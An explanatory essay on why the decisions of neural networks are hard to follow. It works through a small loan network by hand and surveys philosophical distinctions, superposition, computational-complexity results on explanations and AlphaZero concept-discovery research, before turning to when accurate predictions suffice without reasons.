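# Inferential opacity: why it is hard to follow how learned systems reach decisions, and when accuracy is enough without reasons

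## What an opaque inference path is

Inferential opacity means that even specialists cannot explain a computer system's decisions, although they can see every step that produced them. The problem arises mainly in machine learning, where a program's behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Banks use learned systems to score loan applications, hospitals use them to read scans, and the large language models behind chatbots are learned systems too. Most of the powerful ones are neural networks, which use long chains of simple arithmetic to turn an input, such as an application form or a question, into an output, such as a credit score or a reply. The inference path is the series of steps from one input to its output.

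Anyone with full access to a network can print out its inference path, so secrecy cannot be the only reason the path is hard to follow. A network small enough to calculate by hand shows what such a printout contains and where the difficulty begins.

### A loan network worked by hand

Suppose a bank judges applicants on two figures, yearly income and existing debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars. Call the income x1 and the debt x2. The network first computes two intermediate numbers:

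h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 − 2)

Here "max(0, …)" means: keep the result if it is positive, and otherwise put zero. A last line combines the two:

score = 2·h1 − 3·h2

The bank approves the loan if the score is at least 2. For an applicant who earns 50,000 and owes 30,000, x1 is 5 and x2 is 3. Then h1 is 2, h2 is 1, and the score is 4 − 3 = 1, so the bank refuses the loan.

The network's parameters are the numbers that stay the same for every applicant, such as the 2 and the −3 in the last line. There are nine, because each of the three formulas has two weights, which multiply the incoming values, and one bias, a constant added to the result. The formulas above omit any weight or bias that is zero. The numbers h1 and h2 are activations, which change from one applicant to the next. The unit that computes an activation is called a neuron, and neurons that work in parallel on the same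 inputs form a layer. One run from the inputs to the score is called a forward pass. Larger networks are built the same way. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) defines a neural network as repeatedly composed neurons, each applying a simple threshold-like function to a weighted sum plus a bias.

A loan officer can read off the forward pass why this applicant did not get the loan. The first activation is the surplus, the amount by which income exceeds debt. The second is the excess debt, the part of the debt above 20,000. The applicant's surplus added four points and her excess debt subtracted three, leaving a score of one, but the bank required two. She can use this explanation to check whether the bank has her debt right, or to object that 20,000 is a harsh threshold for someone with a student loan. She can also work out that a debt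 of 28,000 would have been low enough.

But "surplus" and "excess debt" are names that a person chose, and the formulas suit the names because the same person chose those too. Training supplies no names, and it need not supply tidy formulas either. Here is another network:

a = max(0, 0.4·x1 − 0.4·x2)

b = max(0, 1.5·x2 − 3)

score = 5·a − 2·b

For the same applicant, a is 0.8, b is 1.5, and the score is again 1. The two networks agree on every possible applicant because the last line undoes each change in the lines above it. Since they make the same errors, training based only on errors doesn't favor the version with readable units. Someone who saw the second network first would have to work out that 0.8 is four-tenths of a surplus, which takes a minute with two hidden neurons.

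### Where the parameters come from

People choose a network's architecture (how many neurons there are and which feeds which), its training data, and its loss, a measure of how far the outputs are from the right answers. Training then searches for parameters that make the loss small, usually by gradient descent. This method computes how fast the loss would change as each parameter increased, then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

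One step of this is easy to do for the loan network. Say the bank's staff once scored past applicants by hand and the network should reproduce their scores. Partway through training, the hidden formulas are already in place but the last line still reads 2·h1 − 1·h2. The applicant with income 5 and debt 3 now gets a score of 3, where the staff gave 1. With the squared error as the loss, the loss is 4. The rates of change for the two weights in the last line are 2 × (3 − 1) × h1 = 8 and 2 × (3 − 1) × h2 = 4. If each weight moves by 0.05 times its rate, the weights become 1.6 and −1.2. The score falls to 2 and the loss to 1. (A real run would adjust the other seven parameters in the same step.)

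The step made the network better on this applicant. It also lowered the first weight from 2, its value in the finished network, to 1.6, and later steps on other applicants would have to raise it again. By the end of training, every parameter is the sum of many such adjustments that nobody chose.

A short program can produce a very large network. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) notes that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, yet the trained network consists of millions of weights. Language models are far larger, with billions and sometimes trillions of parameters, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why language models are so hard to understand* (2025). Nobody can work out good values for these parameters beforehand, so researchers start with random values and adjust them through training.

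### A record of the arithmetic and a reason

An older kind of artificial intelligence had much less of this trouble. MYCIN, a program Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on serious bacterial infections, used several hundred if-then rules that its makers had written with specialists' help. One rule was roughly this: if the patient has bacteria in the blood with no other known source, the sample came from a part of the body that is normally sterile, and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, then there is fairly good evidence that the organism is *Bacteroides*. When the program requested a fact, the doctor could type WHY, and MYCIN printed the rule it was trying to apply. Typing HOW brought up the rules behind a conclusion. These printed rules were the program's inference path, written in the doctor's own vocabulary.

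Facchini and Termine observe in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* that most researchers on explainable AI still treat rule-based systems and simple statistical formulas as the model of a transparent system. But even the rule-based system MYCIN could not fully explain its decisions. Its trace could show the rule against giving tetracycline to young children, but not the reason for the rule, which is that the drug stains growing teeth. A doctor could supply that reason because the rule was stated in terms of children and tetracycline.

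A neural network can also produce a trace, and a more complete one. Duede (2022) grants in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that deep networks are "fully transparent" in the mathematical sense, because every connection weight can be inspected. But they lack an interpretation of those numbers that would let a person understand how the parts contribute to the output. The trace is also very long. A language model of the simplest design performs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each word fragment it processes, so for a model with 100 billion parameters, the record for a single fragment would fill about two billion pages at fifty multiplications to a page.

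Philosophers had already met this situation in work on computer simulation. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, borrows an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg. If a computer could follow every molecule in a glass of water, it would produce what Weinberg calls "a mountain of computer tape", and no one could find the turbulence or the temperature in it. The tape would record every molecule, but a reader would still need to know which combinations of its numbers amount to a temperature.

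A step in a record is a reason only if a person can check it against the case, dispute whether it should count, and say what it would imply for the next case. "Debt exceeds 20,000" meets that standard. "Neuron 4,117 in layer 30 has the value 0.83" is exact, but nobody can use it in these ways until someone finds out what the value represents.

The distinction also bears on an argument by the philosopher Eric Schliesser. In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026), he points out that investigators learn from an air crash by working backwards from the flight recorder and the wreckage, and argues that language models have no equivalent, so people learn less from their failures. The worry is sound, but the lack of a recorder is only part of the problem. A company that runs a model can save the activations of a forward pass if it pays for the storage.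 But a flight recorder is useful because its channels have names, such as altitude and airspeed, and activations have no such labels.

### Inference-opacity and training-opacity

The computer scientist and philosopher Anders Søgaard distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives output y for input x. It is training-opaque when they cannot say how, in general, the training data produced its parameters.

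These definitions concern experts who can inspect the model, so a model is not opaque merely because a customer cannot understand it or a company refuses to show it. The words "in general" mean that a network can be inference-opaque even if someone can explain some of its outputs.

The refused applicant could receive either of two answers to her question. "Your excess debt outweighed your surplus" is about inference. "Past borrowers with finances like yours often failed to repay" is about training. A bank might be able to give one and not the other. The loan network is easy to follow whichever way its nine parameters arose. But if they came out of thousands of applications in a random order that nobody kept, an expert could not tell by looking at them why one weight is −3 and not −2.8. (Søgaard argues that a model's size is by itself enough to make it inference-opaque.)

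Stein and Raidl draw similar distinctions. Their "prediction opacity" is ignorance of which real-world patterns a network has encoded. Their "learning opacity" covers everything puzzling about how the weights evolve, not only the origin of particular parameters. It includes grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to handle new ones correctly. These puzzles remain even for the people who designed the training run and have full access to it.

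Both pairs of terms come from an older and broader notion. For Humphreys, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time, meaning the parts that bear on whether to believe the result. It is essentially opaque if the person, given the kind of being they are, cannot know them all. Humphreys was writing about simulations, whose equations people write themselves, so this sort of opacity did not begin with machine learning. Whether large networks are essentially opaque to human beings depends on which elements count as relevant. If every multiplication counts, they are essentially opaque and will stay so. If only some higher-level steps count, a person might come to know all of those without reading the two billion pages. Humphreys allows for this possibility, noting that a step one reader of a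 mathematical proof needs may be trivial to another.

Jenna Burrell identifies three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, the technical illiteracy of the people affected, and the way algorithms operate at the scale at which organisations apply them. A court order could end the secrecy, and a hired expert could make up for the illiteracy. Inference-opacity is the opacity that may remain after both remedies.

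Kathleen Creel distinguishes three levels of understanding a computation: the algorithm it follows, the code that implements it, and the particular run on particular hardware and data. Søgaard's two kinds of opacity are both at the level of the algorithm. An engineer may know a network's code and hardware thoroughly and still not know what procedure its weights carry out.

Florian Boge distinguishes how-opacity, which concerns how a network changes in response to data, from what-opacity, which concerns what it has learned. How-opacity is close to training-opacity. What-opacity overlaps with inference-opacity but focuses more on the subject matter, for example what the network has learned about tumours or borrowers.

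Facchini and Termine argue that whether a system is opaque depends on who is asking and for what purpose, not on the system alone. Neuroscientists who study vision may find a neural network more transparent than a set of rules, because the network shows how something built a little like a brain could perform the task. A molecular biologist who wants to know how a mutation leads to a disease may find a short decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions) just as opaque as a deep network, since neither reveals the biological mechanism.

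The biologist in the example can follow the tree but lacks knowledge of the disease. Her case is a good warning, but Facchini and Termine classify it separately from an opaque inference path, as "link opacity". The loan network is limited in the same way, because its path is clear from end to end but doesn't explain why people with large debts fail to repay.

### The objection that nothing is unknown

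Some cognitive scientists think much of this vocabulary is a mistake. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) argue that people do know how neural networks work, "because we designed and built them". Engineers know each network's structure, its purpose and the mathematical function it is supposed to approximate. Guest and colleagues consider it "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to call such a network a black box, since the air of mystery helps to sell the product. They add that unpredictable behaviour does not settle whether people understand a system, because experts understand pendulums and databases even though these also behave in ways experts cannot predict or control.

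Much of this is right. A neural network's internals can be inspected, and its arithmetic is simple. We can understand a system without being able to predict its behavior, as with a double pendulum. Being unable to explain an output also doesn't show that the system has a mind, and companies do benefit when customers conclude that it does.

The two sides disagree about the phrase "designed and built." In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write that "Neural networks aren't built; they're grown." They compare finding out how a network performs a task to natural science, where researchers study something they did not design. Both descriptions are partly right. People designed the architecture and the training procedure, but gradient descent set the parameters, which determine what happens to a given applicant.

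The two sides therefore mean different things by "know". Guest and colleagues mean knowing what kind of mechanism a network is and what task it serves, while their opponents mean knowing the procedure that a particular network follows between its input and its output. For example, someone may know the rules of chess and have a chess program's machine code, yet not know whether the program looks three moves ahead or ten. Knowing the intended function is not enough either, because a network intended to predict repayment may have learned some other function that happens to agree with repayment in the training data.

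The preprint's reply is that experts who understand one artificial neuron should also understand thousands, since these are only more of the same. The loan network suggests otherwise, because its two hidden neurons together produce a pattern that neither has alone. Suppose an applicant's income is 50,000 and her debt grows. Each further 10,000 of debt lowers her score by two points while her debt is below 20,000, by five between 20,000 and 50,000, and by only three beyond 50,000, where the surplus is already zero. The penalty for further debt therefore drops once she owes more than she earns. A bank that understood each neuron completely could approve the network without noticing this. An afternoon's algebra is enough to find every such pattern in a network with two hidden neurons, but nobody can do the same by hand for one with billions of parameters.

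Guest and her co-authors do concede that people do not understand the data a model has stored in compressed form. This brings the sides closer than their language suggests, because there are many ways to compress the same data. A network can store a million worked additions as a table or as a procedure for adding. Both give the same answers to those million sums, but knowing which one the network contains would tell a user whether to trust it on a new sum.

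## Finding what makes a path hard to follow

The loan network and a language model both run on weighted sums and cut-offs, but an expert can follow only the loan network. The language model is far larger and has many more layers, and nobody chose what its neurons stand for. The remedy depends on which of these differences makes it hard to follow. A smaller model should help if the problem is size, but it may help little if the problem is the unlabelled neurons, because someone would still have to work out what they stand for.

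### Adding one property at a time

In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) examines five possible causes of opacity. Networks are large. They are continuous, meaning that they calculate with decimals rather than only yes-or-no values. They are nonlinear, so the output is not simply proportional to the input. They are instrumental, his word for relying on internal quantities that have no assigned meaning. Their training is incremental, adjusting them batch by batch in a particular order.

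Søgaard takes a model that people already find transparent, adds one property, and asks whether the result is opaque. Removing one property from an opaque network would be a poor test, because the network could remain opaque for other reasons. He starts with a small decision tree and a small naive Bayes classifier. To judge whether a film review is positive, a naive Bayes classifier looks up how often each word in the review occurred in past positive and negative reviews, and treats each word as a separate piece of evidence.

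Of the five properties, he concludes, only size is enough to cause inference-opacity. If a 50-word review contains four positive words and two negative ones, the explanation is that the four outweigh the two. But people can hold only a few items in mind, so as the reviews and the vocabulary grow, a list of the words that counted no longer explains the decision. A decision tree with thousands of nested questions is hard to follow for the same reason. Size doesn't cause training-opacity, however, because each parameter of even a huge naive Bayes classifier is a simple statistic that anyone with the training reviews can recompute.

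Continuity alone doesn't make a path hard to follow, since people can follow the small classifier, which already works with probabilities. Nonlinearity alone doesn't either. People can follow decision trees, which are nonlinear, and many income taxes, which work like a neuron's cut-off, with nothing due below a threshold and a fixed rate above it. Søgaard also chains two threshold rules. The first turns x into 3x + 4 if x is above 30 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The second takes the result and, if it is above 15, multiplies it by 4 and adds 3. A reader can still work out that numbers up to 15 stay the same, numbers above 15 and up to 30 become 4x + 3, and larger numbers become 12x + 19.

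On instrumentality, he points out that scientists constantly combine quantities. Momentum is mass times velocity, and mass is volume times density. A hidden neuron that combines two inputs is no more mysterious than these. The second version of the loan network supports him, since a few minutes of algebra was enough to work out what its unnamed neurons measured.

Incrementality has no bearing on inference. A random draw could in principle produce exactly the parameters that training produced, and the two networks would be equally hard to follow. But incrementality is enough for training-opacity, even in a network with two parameters, once the order of the examples is lost. (There are exceptions, such as ID5R, a method that builds a decision tree one example at a time but always ends with the same tree.)

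Søgaard proposes, based on these verdicts, what he calls a bold empirical hypothesis that no small model is inference-opaque. He admits he has no proof that size is the only cause, but he found no counterexample in the literature. If he is right, making a network's numbers discrete or its formulas linear will not make it transparent unless it also becomes much smaller. Even drastic pruning may not be enough, because removing 95% of the parameters from a million-parameter network still leaves 50,000.

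### Several things called size

Søgaard measures size by the number of parameters, but that number can be a poor guide to the length of an inference path. Deciding on an applicant with a well-balanced decision tree that has a million endpoints takes only about twenty questions, because each question halves the remaining endpoints. Nobody could take in the whole tree, but an expert could explain any single decision by reading out the answers, so the tree's many parameters do not make it inference-opaque.

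A model with very few parameters can also be hard to follow. For example, a network could take an applicant's income on a scale from 0 to 1, double it and, if the result is more than 1, subtract that result from 2. This folds the scale in half, and two neurons can do it. Suppose the network performs this step ten times, which takes seventy parameters, and approves the loan if the final number is above one half. As income rises from 0 to 1, the decision flips 1,024 times. A decision tree that gave the same answers would need a threshold for every flip.

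This network is easy to follow for someone who has been told to "fold the scale in half ten times", but hard for someone who sees only its seventy numbers, rescaled and reordered as training might leave them. Seventy numbers may be few enough for a patient expert to work out, so the example does not refute the conjecture. But it shows that "small" could mean few parameters, few distinct cases or a short description, and that a network can be small in one of these senses and not in another. If a model counts as small only once somebody has a short description of it, the conjecture is true by definition. Researchers faced the same difficulty with a real network, a small one trained on clock arithmetic, and found its method only after careful reverse engineering.

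The word "size" also covers how inputs interact. A model with twenty yes-or-no inputs needs only twenty weights if each input counts separately. If each pair can have its own effect, there are 190 pairs, and if every combination can, there are over a million. In a naive Bayes classifier, each word counts separately however large the vocabulary, so a reader can always tell what one word contributed, whereas in a network that contribution usually depends on the other words.

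The philosopher John Zerilli tried to capture this difference by calling large linear models "intelligible", because a person can inspect them piece by piece, but not "fathomable", because nobody can take them in all at once. Søgaard objects that a nonlinear rule can also be easy to understand, such as "report high confidence if the probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2". This is a good objection to using linearity as the dividing line, but it doesn't refute the idea that some large models can be broken into readable pieces and others can't.

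Critics could therefore say that networks are opaque because they combine several properties, none of which would be enough alone. Søgaard replies that not every network has all five properties, since some use only yes-or-no parameters and others have no nonlinear step. He adds that other systems, such as online random forests, share the remaining three properties of being large, instrumental and incremental, yet people often consider them transparent. An online random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote and keep updating as data arrive.

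The forest example is not enough to support his argument. If a large forest really is transparent, then size is not sufficient for opacity after all. If only small forests are transparent, they show that instrumentality and incrementality are harmless together in a small model, which leaves open whether unnamed internal quantities make a large model much harder to follow. His test leaves the same question open, because it adds one property at a time to a small, readable model. A lawyer could use a large rule book with clear clauses but not an equally large one in an unknown language, even though the two differ only in "instrumentality".

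Large systems can also have short explanations. The post *Deep neural networks are not opaque* draws an analogy with a gas, whose pressure follows from a few quantities such as temperature and volume. Another example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which the philosophers Raleigh and Knoks (2025) cite alongside Søgaard's paper. Households of two groups live on a grid, and each one moves if too few of its neighbours belong to its own group. Even when every household would accept being in a local minority, the groups often end up sharply divided. A full record would list thousands of moves, but the short explanation is that each departure makes the old neighbourhood less mixed, which prompts others to leave.

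AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) takes such examples as a reason to stop looking for simple mechanisms inside networks. It argues that complex systems do not reduce easily to such mechanisms, and that scientists who study these systems turn to higher-level patterns and statistics instead. That approach is sensible for many purposes, but the gas laws do not predict where one molecule will go, and Schelling's explanation does not account for why a particular family moved to a particular street. The refused applicant's question is also about a single case, so a summary that holds only on average will not answer it. She needs one that identifies the steps in her own case, and those steps may be hard to separate because of how networks store what they have learned.

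### Features that share neurons

A feature is a property that a network represents in its activations, such as "this text is about Texas". A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so naming the neurons of a large network is harder than the long but simple job it would be if each stood for exactly one feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Olah and colleagues, 2022) showed how this can happen in networks small enough to draw. Each network had to compress a list of features into a smaller number of dimensions and then restore the list. When the features were rarely present, the networks stored more of them than they had dimensions, which is called superposition.

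Three features in two dimensions are enough to see how it works. Suppose two neurons in a bank's network have to record three facts about an applicant. The network gives each fact a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

student loan: (1, 0)

self-employed: (−0.5, 0.87)

moved recently: (−0.5, −0.87)

The two numbers in each pair are the activations of the two neurons. To read a fact back, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that fact's pair and adds the results. An applicant with only a student loan produces the activations (1, 0), and the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. Replacing the negatives with 0, as the loan network's neurons do, gives the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. The method also works for an applicant with only one of the other two facts.

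If an applicant has a student loan and is also self-employed, the two directions add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. The cut-off changes the −1 to 0, so the network recovers the right two facts at half strength. If an applicant has all three facts, the directions cancel to (0, 0). The activations are then the same as for someone with none of the facts, so no later layer can distinguish the two applicants.

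Whether the three facts should share neurons depends on how often they coincide. Suppose each is true of one applicant in a hundred, independently of the others. Two or more then coincide for about three applicants in ten thousand. The alternative is to give two of the facts a neuron each and drop the third, which loses information about one applicant in a hundred. The average squared error is more than sixty times smaller with sharing. If each fact is true of half the applicants, sharing is slightly worse, with an average error of 0.56 against 0.50. Because gradient descent only lowers the error, it favors mixing rare features together over keeping them separate.

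Elhage and colleagues found this pattern in trained networks. When all five features were always present, a network with two dimensions stored only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The team also built a small network that computed absolute values while its features were in superposition, so superposition can affect how a network calculates as well as how it stores features.

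As a result, a single activation no longer has a single meaning. If the first neuron's activation is −0.5, the applicant may be self-employed or may have moved recently, and only the second neuron's activation shows which. An expert who knows the three directions can tell immediately. In a language model, nobody knows beforehand what the directions are or how many there are, so researchers have to search for them with tools such as sparse dictionaries. The ambiguity arises even with two neurons, but it is far harder to resolve in a larger network.

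*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) later examined which features a network stores. In its toy networks, which had 1,000 features, each feature's direction had either about full length or almost none, and frequent features were more likely to be stored. Changing weight decay, a training setting that controls how large the weights become, changed how much superposition the networks used. If large models behave similarly, rare facts are the most likely to be missing from an inference path, and no explanation method could find them there.

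Researchers disagree about how far this picture extends. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions whether finding that some features are directions shows that everything a network does consists of such features. Toy networks cannot settle this, because their designers chose the list of features in advance. Nobody has such a list for a trained language model, and part of what the model computes may not divide into features at all.

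### The cost of searching for a reason

Even if we understood every neuron perfectly, finding the reason for one decision might take too much computation. Computer scientists can study this question exactly if they define what counts as a reason. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) does this for models whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no. One of its definitions is the "sufficient reason", a set of facts about the applicant that settles the decision whatever the other facts are, and smaller sets are more informative.

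Suppose a linear model gives 4 points for a steady job, 3 for owning a home, 2 for a long-standing account and 1 for a guarantor, and approves applicants with at least 5 points. An applicant with the account and the guarantor but no steady job or home scores 3 and is refused. "No steady job" is not a sufficient reason for the refusal, because the other three facts could still add up to 6 points. "No steady job and no home" is sufficient, because the other two can add up to only 3. Finding the smallest sufficient reason in a linear model is always this easy. It just requires ranking the facts by how much they pushed towards the decision, then adding them from the top until the remaining facts could not reverse it.

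A decision tree is harder in this respect, even though it looks more readable. The path through the tree always gives a sufficient reason, but perhaps not the smallest. If the tree tests the bank account first, the account appears on the path even when job and home determine the decision whatever the account shows. Finding the smallest reason may require trying many combinations of facts, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten facts out of a hundred.

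Even checking a proposed reason is hard in a network. If the reason fixes ten facts out of a hundred, the other ninety can vary in more than 10^27 combinations, and any one of those combinations might reverse the decision. A search for the smallest reason has to repeat this check for each candidate it considers.

Complexity theory sorts such problems by how the work grows with the size of the model. A problem is in polynomial time, "fast" in the table below, if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a "yes" quickly once it has the evidence, but no fast method for finding that evidence exists unless P equals NP, which complexity theorists generally assume to be false. For a coNP-complete problem the quick check is for a "no". Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still: a machine that answered every NP question instantly would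 still have a hard search left. #P-complete problems are the counting versions. Barceló and colleagues prove the following:

| Question about one decision | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Do these facts settle it? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of facts that settles it? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
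| How many possible applicants with these facts get a loan? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

One question is easier to answer for linear models than for trees, and another is harder, so neither type of model is more interpretable in every respect. Networks are never easier than linear models or trees. Depth also adds to the difficulty. Under a further standard assumption and a limit on the precision of the weights, finding the smallest change is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

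These results partly support Søgaard. With twenty inputs, a computer can try all million or so combinations, so none of the four questions is a practical problem for a small enough model of any kind. But a linear model and a network with the same number of parameters can differ enormously in how fast the work grows with size, because their parts combine differently. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) finds the same for models that vote. A combination of a few decision trees remains efficient to explain, but even a small, fixed number of linear models can be intractable to explain together, although each is easy alone.

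*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines the neurons inside a network, whereas Barceló's questions treat the network as a whole and concern only its inputs. A circuit is a group of components in a network, together with the connections between them, that is said to carry out a particular task. The simplest version of the search looks for a small set of neurons that gives the same output as the full network for one input when all the other neurons are switched off. For an applicant with an income of 50,000 and a debt of 10,000, the loan network's surplus neuron is such a circuit, because it alone brings the score to 8.

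Many versions of this search are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, and keeping the network shallow does not generally make them tractable. For the hard versions, Adolfi and colleagues also rule out fast methods that would find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or arbitrarily close to it in proportion, or that would be right with high probability.

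They also identify modest goals that are achievable. One is to find a working circuit that contains at least one neuron known to be essential to it, even if other neurons in it are unnecessary. This takes little computation. If a program switches off a network's neurons one after another, the output is right at the start and wrong by the end, so at some point switching off a single neuron makes it wrong. By repeatedly halving the range, the program can find such a point among a million neurons in about twenty trials. The result is a true statement about what the network needs, though not the shortest explanation.

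These hardness results concern the worst case. They show that no method can be fast and correct on every network, and the proofs rely on specially constructed networks. A neuron that computes max(0, 1 − x) swaps 0 and 1, so it acts as a logical "not", and similar neurons can compute "and" and "or". A network can therefore encode any logic puzzle, and explaining its decision may amount to solving the puzzle. A network that has learned to score loans might be much more orderly. Engineers routinely solve large instances of NP-complete problems in chip design, because the instances they meet have structure that a program can exploit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees despite the hardness results.

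Adolfi and colleagues believe the worst case is relevant to practice, citing experiments in which existing search methods disagree with one another or return circuits that do not match the network's behaviour. These failures could mean that the problem is hard on real networks, or only that the methods are immature. A firmer conclusion is that a program that quickly reports "the smallest reason" for a large network's decision must either exploit some special structure or return a guess, and its makers should be able to say which.

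Fast algorithms wouldn't guarantee understanding either. The smallest sufficient reason for a decision might contain four thousand facts, and a computer could find it in a second without helping anyone understand the decision. Barceló and colleagues accept this, and offer their measure for comparison with human judgements of interpretability, not as a replacement for them.

### Concepts people lack

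So far the difficulty has been finding familiar ideas, such as "surplus" or "self-employed", in an unfamiliar form. But a network may also use ideas that no person has. Chess is a good place to look for these, because people have recorded their knowledge of the game for centuries and programs now play far better than any human. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, but McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many of its internal representations correspond closely to human chess concepts.

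Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, studied the remainder. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations, much like the directions in the superposition example. AlphaZero chooses a move by trying out many possible continuations, so in any given position it prefers one line of play and rejects others. The researchers looked for a direction with as few non-zero numbers as possible, along which the activations scored at least as high at every step of the preferred line as in the rejected ones. Such a direction may represent the aim of the preferred line.

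Most candidate concepts were useless or already familiar, so the team filtered them. They started from positions in which a late version of AlphaZero and a slightly weaker one disagreed about the best move. To test whether each concept was teachable, they trained an early version of the program on example positions and checked whether it found the right moves in new ones. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts. A novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest, keeping a concept only if the team could reconstruct it better from the activations of AlphaZero's own games than from those of human games.

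Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved puzzles unaided. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but no verbal explanation. Finally they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

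| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 correct (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give this average a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small, since thirteen whole-number changes with that mix of rises and falls imply a standard error of at least 0.3. Even with an error of 0.3, the average gain would be clearly above zero.

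It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. No comparison group studied other AlphaZero games for the same length of time, so the grandmasters may just have got used to looking for strange moves. The researchers acknowledge this, but argue that players at this level look for strange moves anyway. Differences in puzzle difficulty may also have affected the scores, although the puzzles were assigned to the two test phases at random. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept, which is fair because it had only four participants.

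One of the puzzles illustrates such a concept. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further, to attack, and brought it back to the grandmaster's square after Black pushed a pawn to drive it away. This apparent waste of time drew the pawn forward, which weakened the black king. A few moves later AlphaZero could give up its queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a terrible trade, and come out ahead. Without that pawn move White would have been losing. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards, and called a plan from another of them useful but "not natural".

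Each plan makes sense once someone has seen it played out, and chess players know each of its ingredients. Yet Schut and her co-authors concede that it is not obvious what the puzzles for this concept have in common, or why AlphaZero's network should treat them as one idea. The concept is a direction among thousands of activations, but the grandmasters never had to handle those numbers. If they did learn the concept, they needed only a few examples, and they had been missing the idea itself rather than struggling with something too large to state.

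They could learn from examples because a chess position has a best move that a program can supply. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), a summary of a magazine article about the same research, notes that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and that scientists are unlikely to be satisfied with a method they cannot explain to their colleagues. Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics, expects that computers will probably soon produce solutions that physicists do not understand, which he finds unacceptable. He hopes that other tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, will break such solutions into manageable pieces.

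## Deciding when accurate predictions are enough without reasons

Krenn objects to solutions that physicists cannot understand, because understanding is part of their goal. A sailor deciding whether to leave harbour tomorrow has less reason to object to an unexplained forecast, since one that is nearly always right keeps her safe whether or not anyone can explain it. The people who build learned systems also mostly judge them by their results, starting in training.

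### A loss that scores only the answer

A network that sorts cases into classes usually gives each class a probability. The standard loss for one example is −ln p, which depends only on p, the probability that the network gave to the right label. The loss is 0.693 when p is 0.5, 0.105 when p is 0.9, and 0.010 when p is 0.99.

Suppose two networks both assign a 0.9 probability of default to a past borrower who failed to repay. One bases this figure on the size of her debts, and the other on her postcode, because many of her neighbours defaulted. Each has a loss of 0.105 for her. If the two networks' predictions also match for every other borrower in the training data, their total losses are equal, so the loss gives no reason to prefer the one that used her debts.

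Gradient descent changes what happens inside a network, but it strengthens whatever helped produce the right answer, whether that was the debt or the postcode. Developers often add other terms to the loss, such as a penalty on large weights, but this penalty doesn't select for good reasons. They can also penalise a network for relying on postcodes, but only if they already know that postcodes are a bad reason, and for most of what a large network picks up, nobody has a list of bad reasons.

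Developers select among finished networks in the same way. They compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and keep the network with the highest score. Testing on new cases will show if a network has merely memorised its examples, but if those cases come from the same bank's files, the test won't reveal the postcode network's shortcut.

### Predicting and explaining as separate jobs

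Statisticians argued about judging models by predictive accuracy alone long before neural networks were widespread. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) divided his profession into two cultures. By his estimate, 98% of statisticians assumed a formula for the process that produced their data, fitted its parameters and drew conclusions from them. The other 2% treated that process as unknown and judged a model only by how well it predicted new cases. When Breiman described his decision trees to a prominent statistician, the man first asked, "What's the model for the data?"

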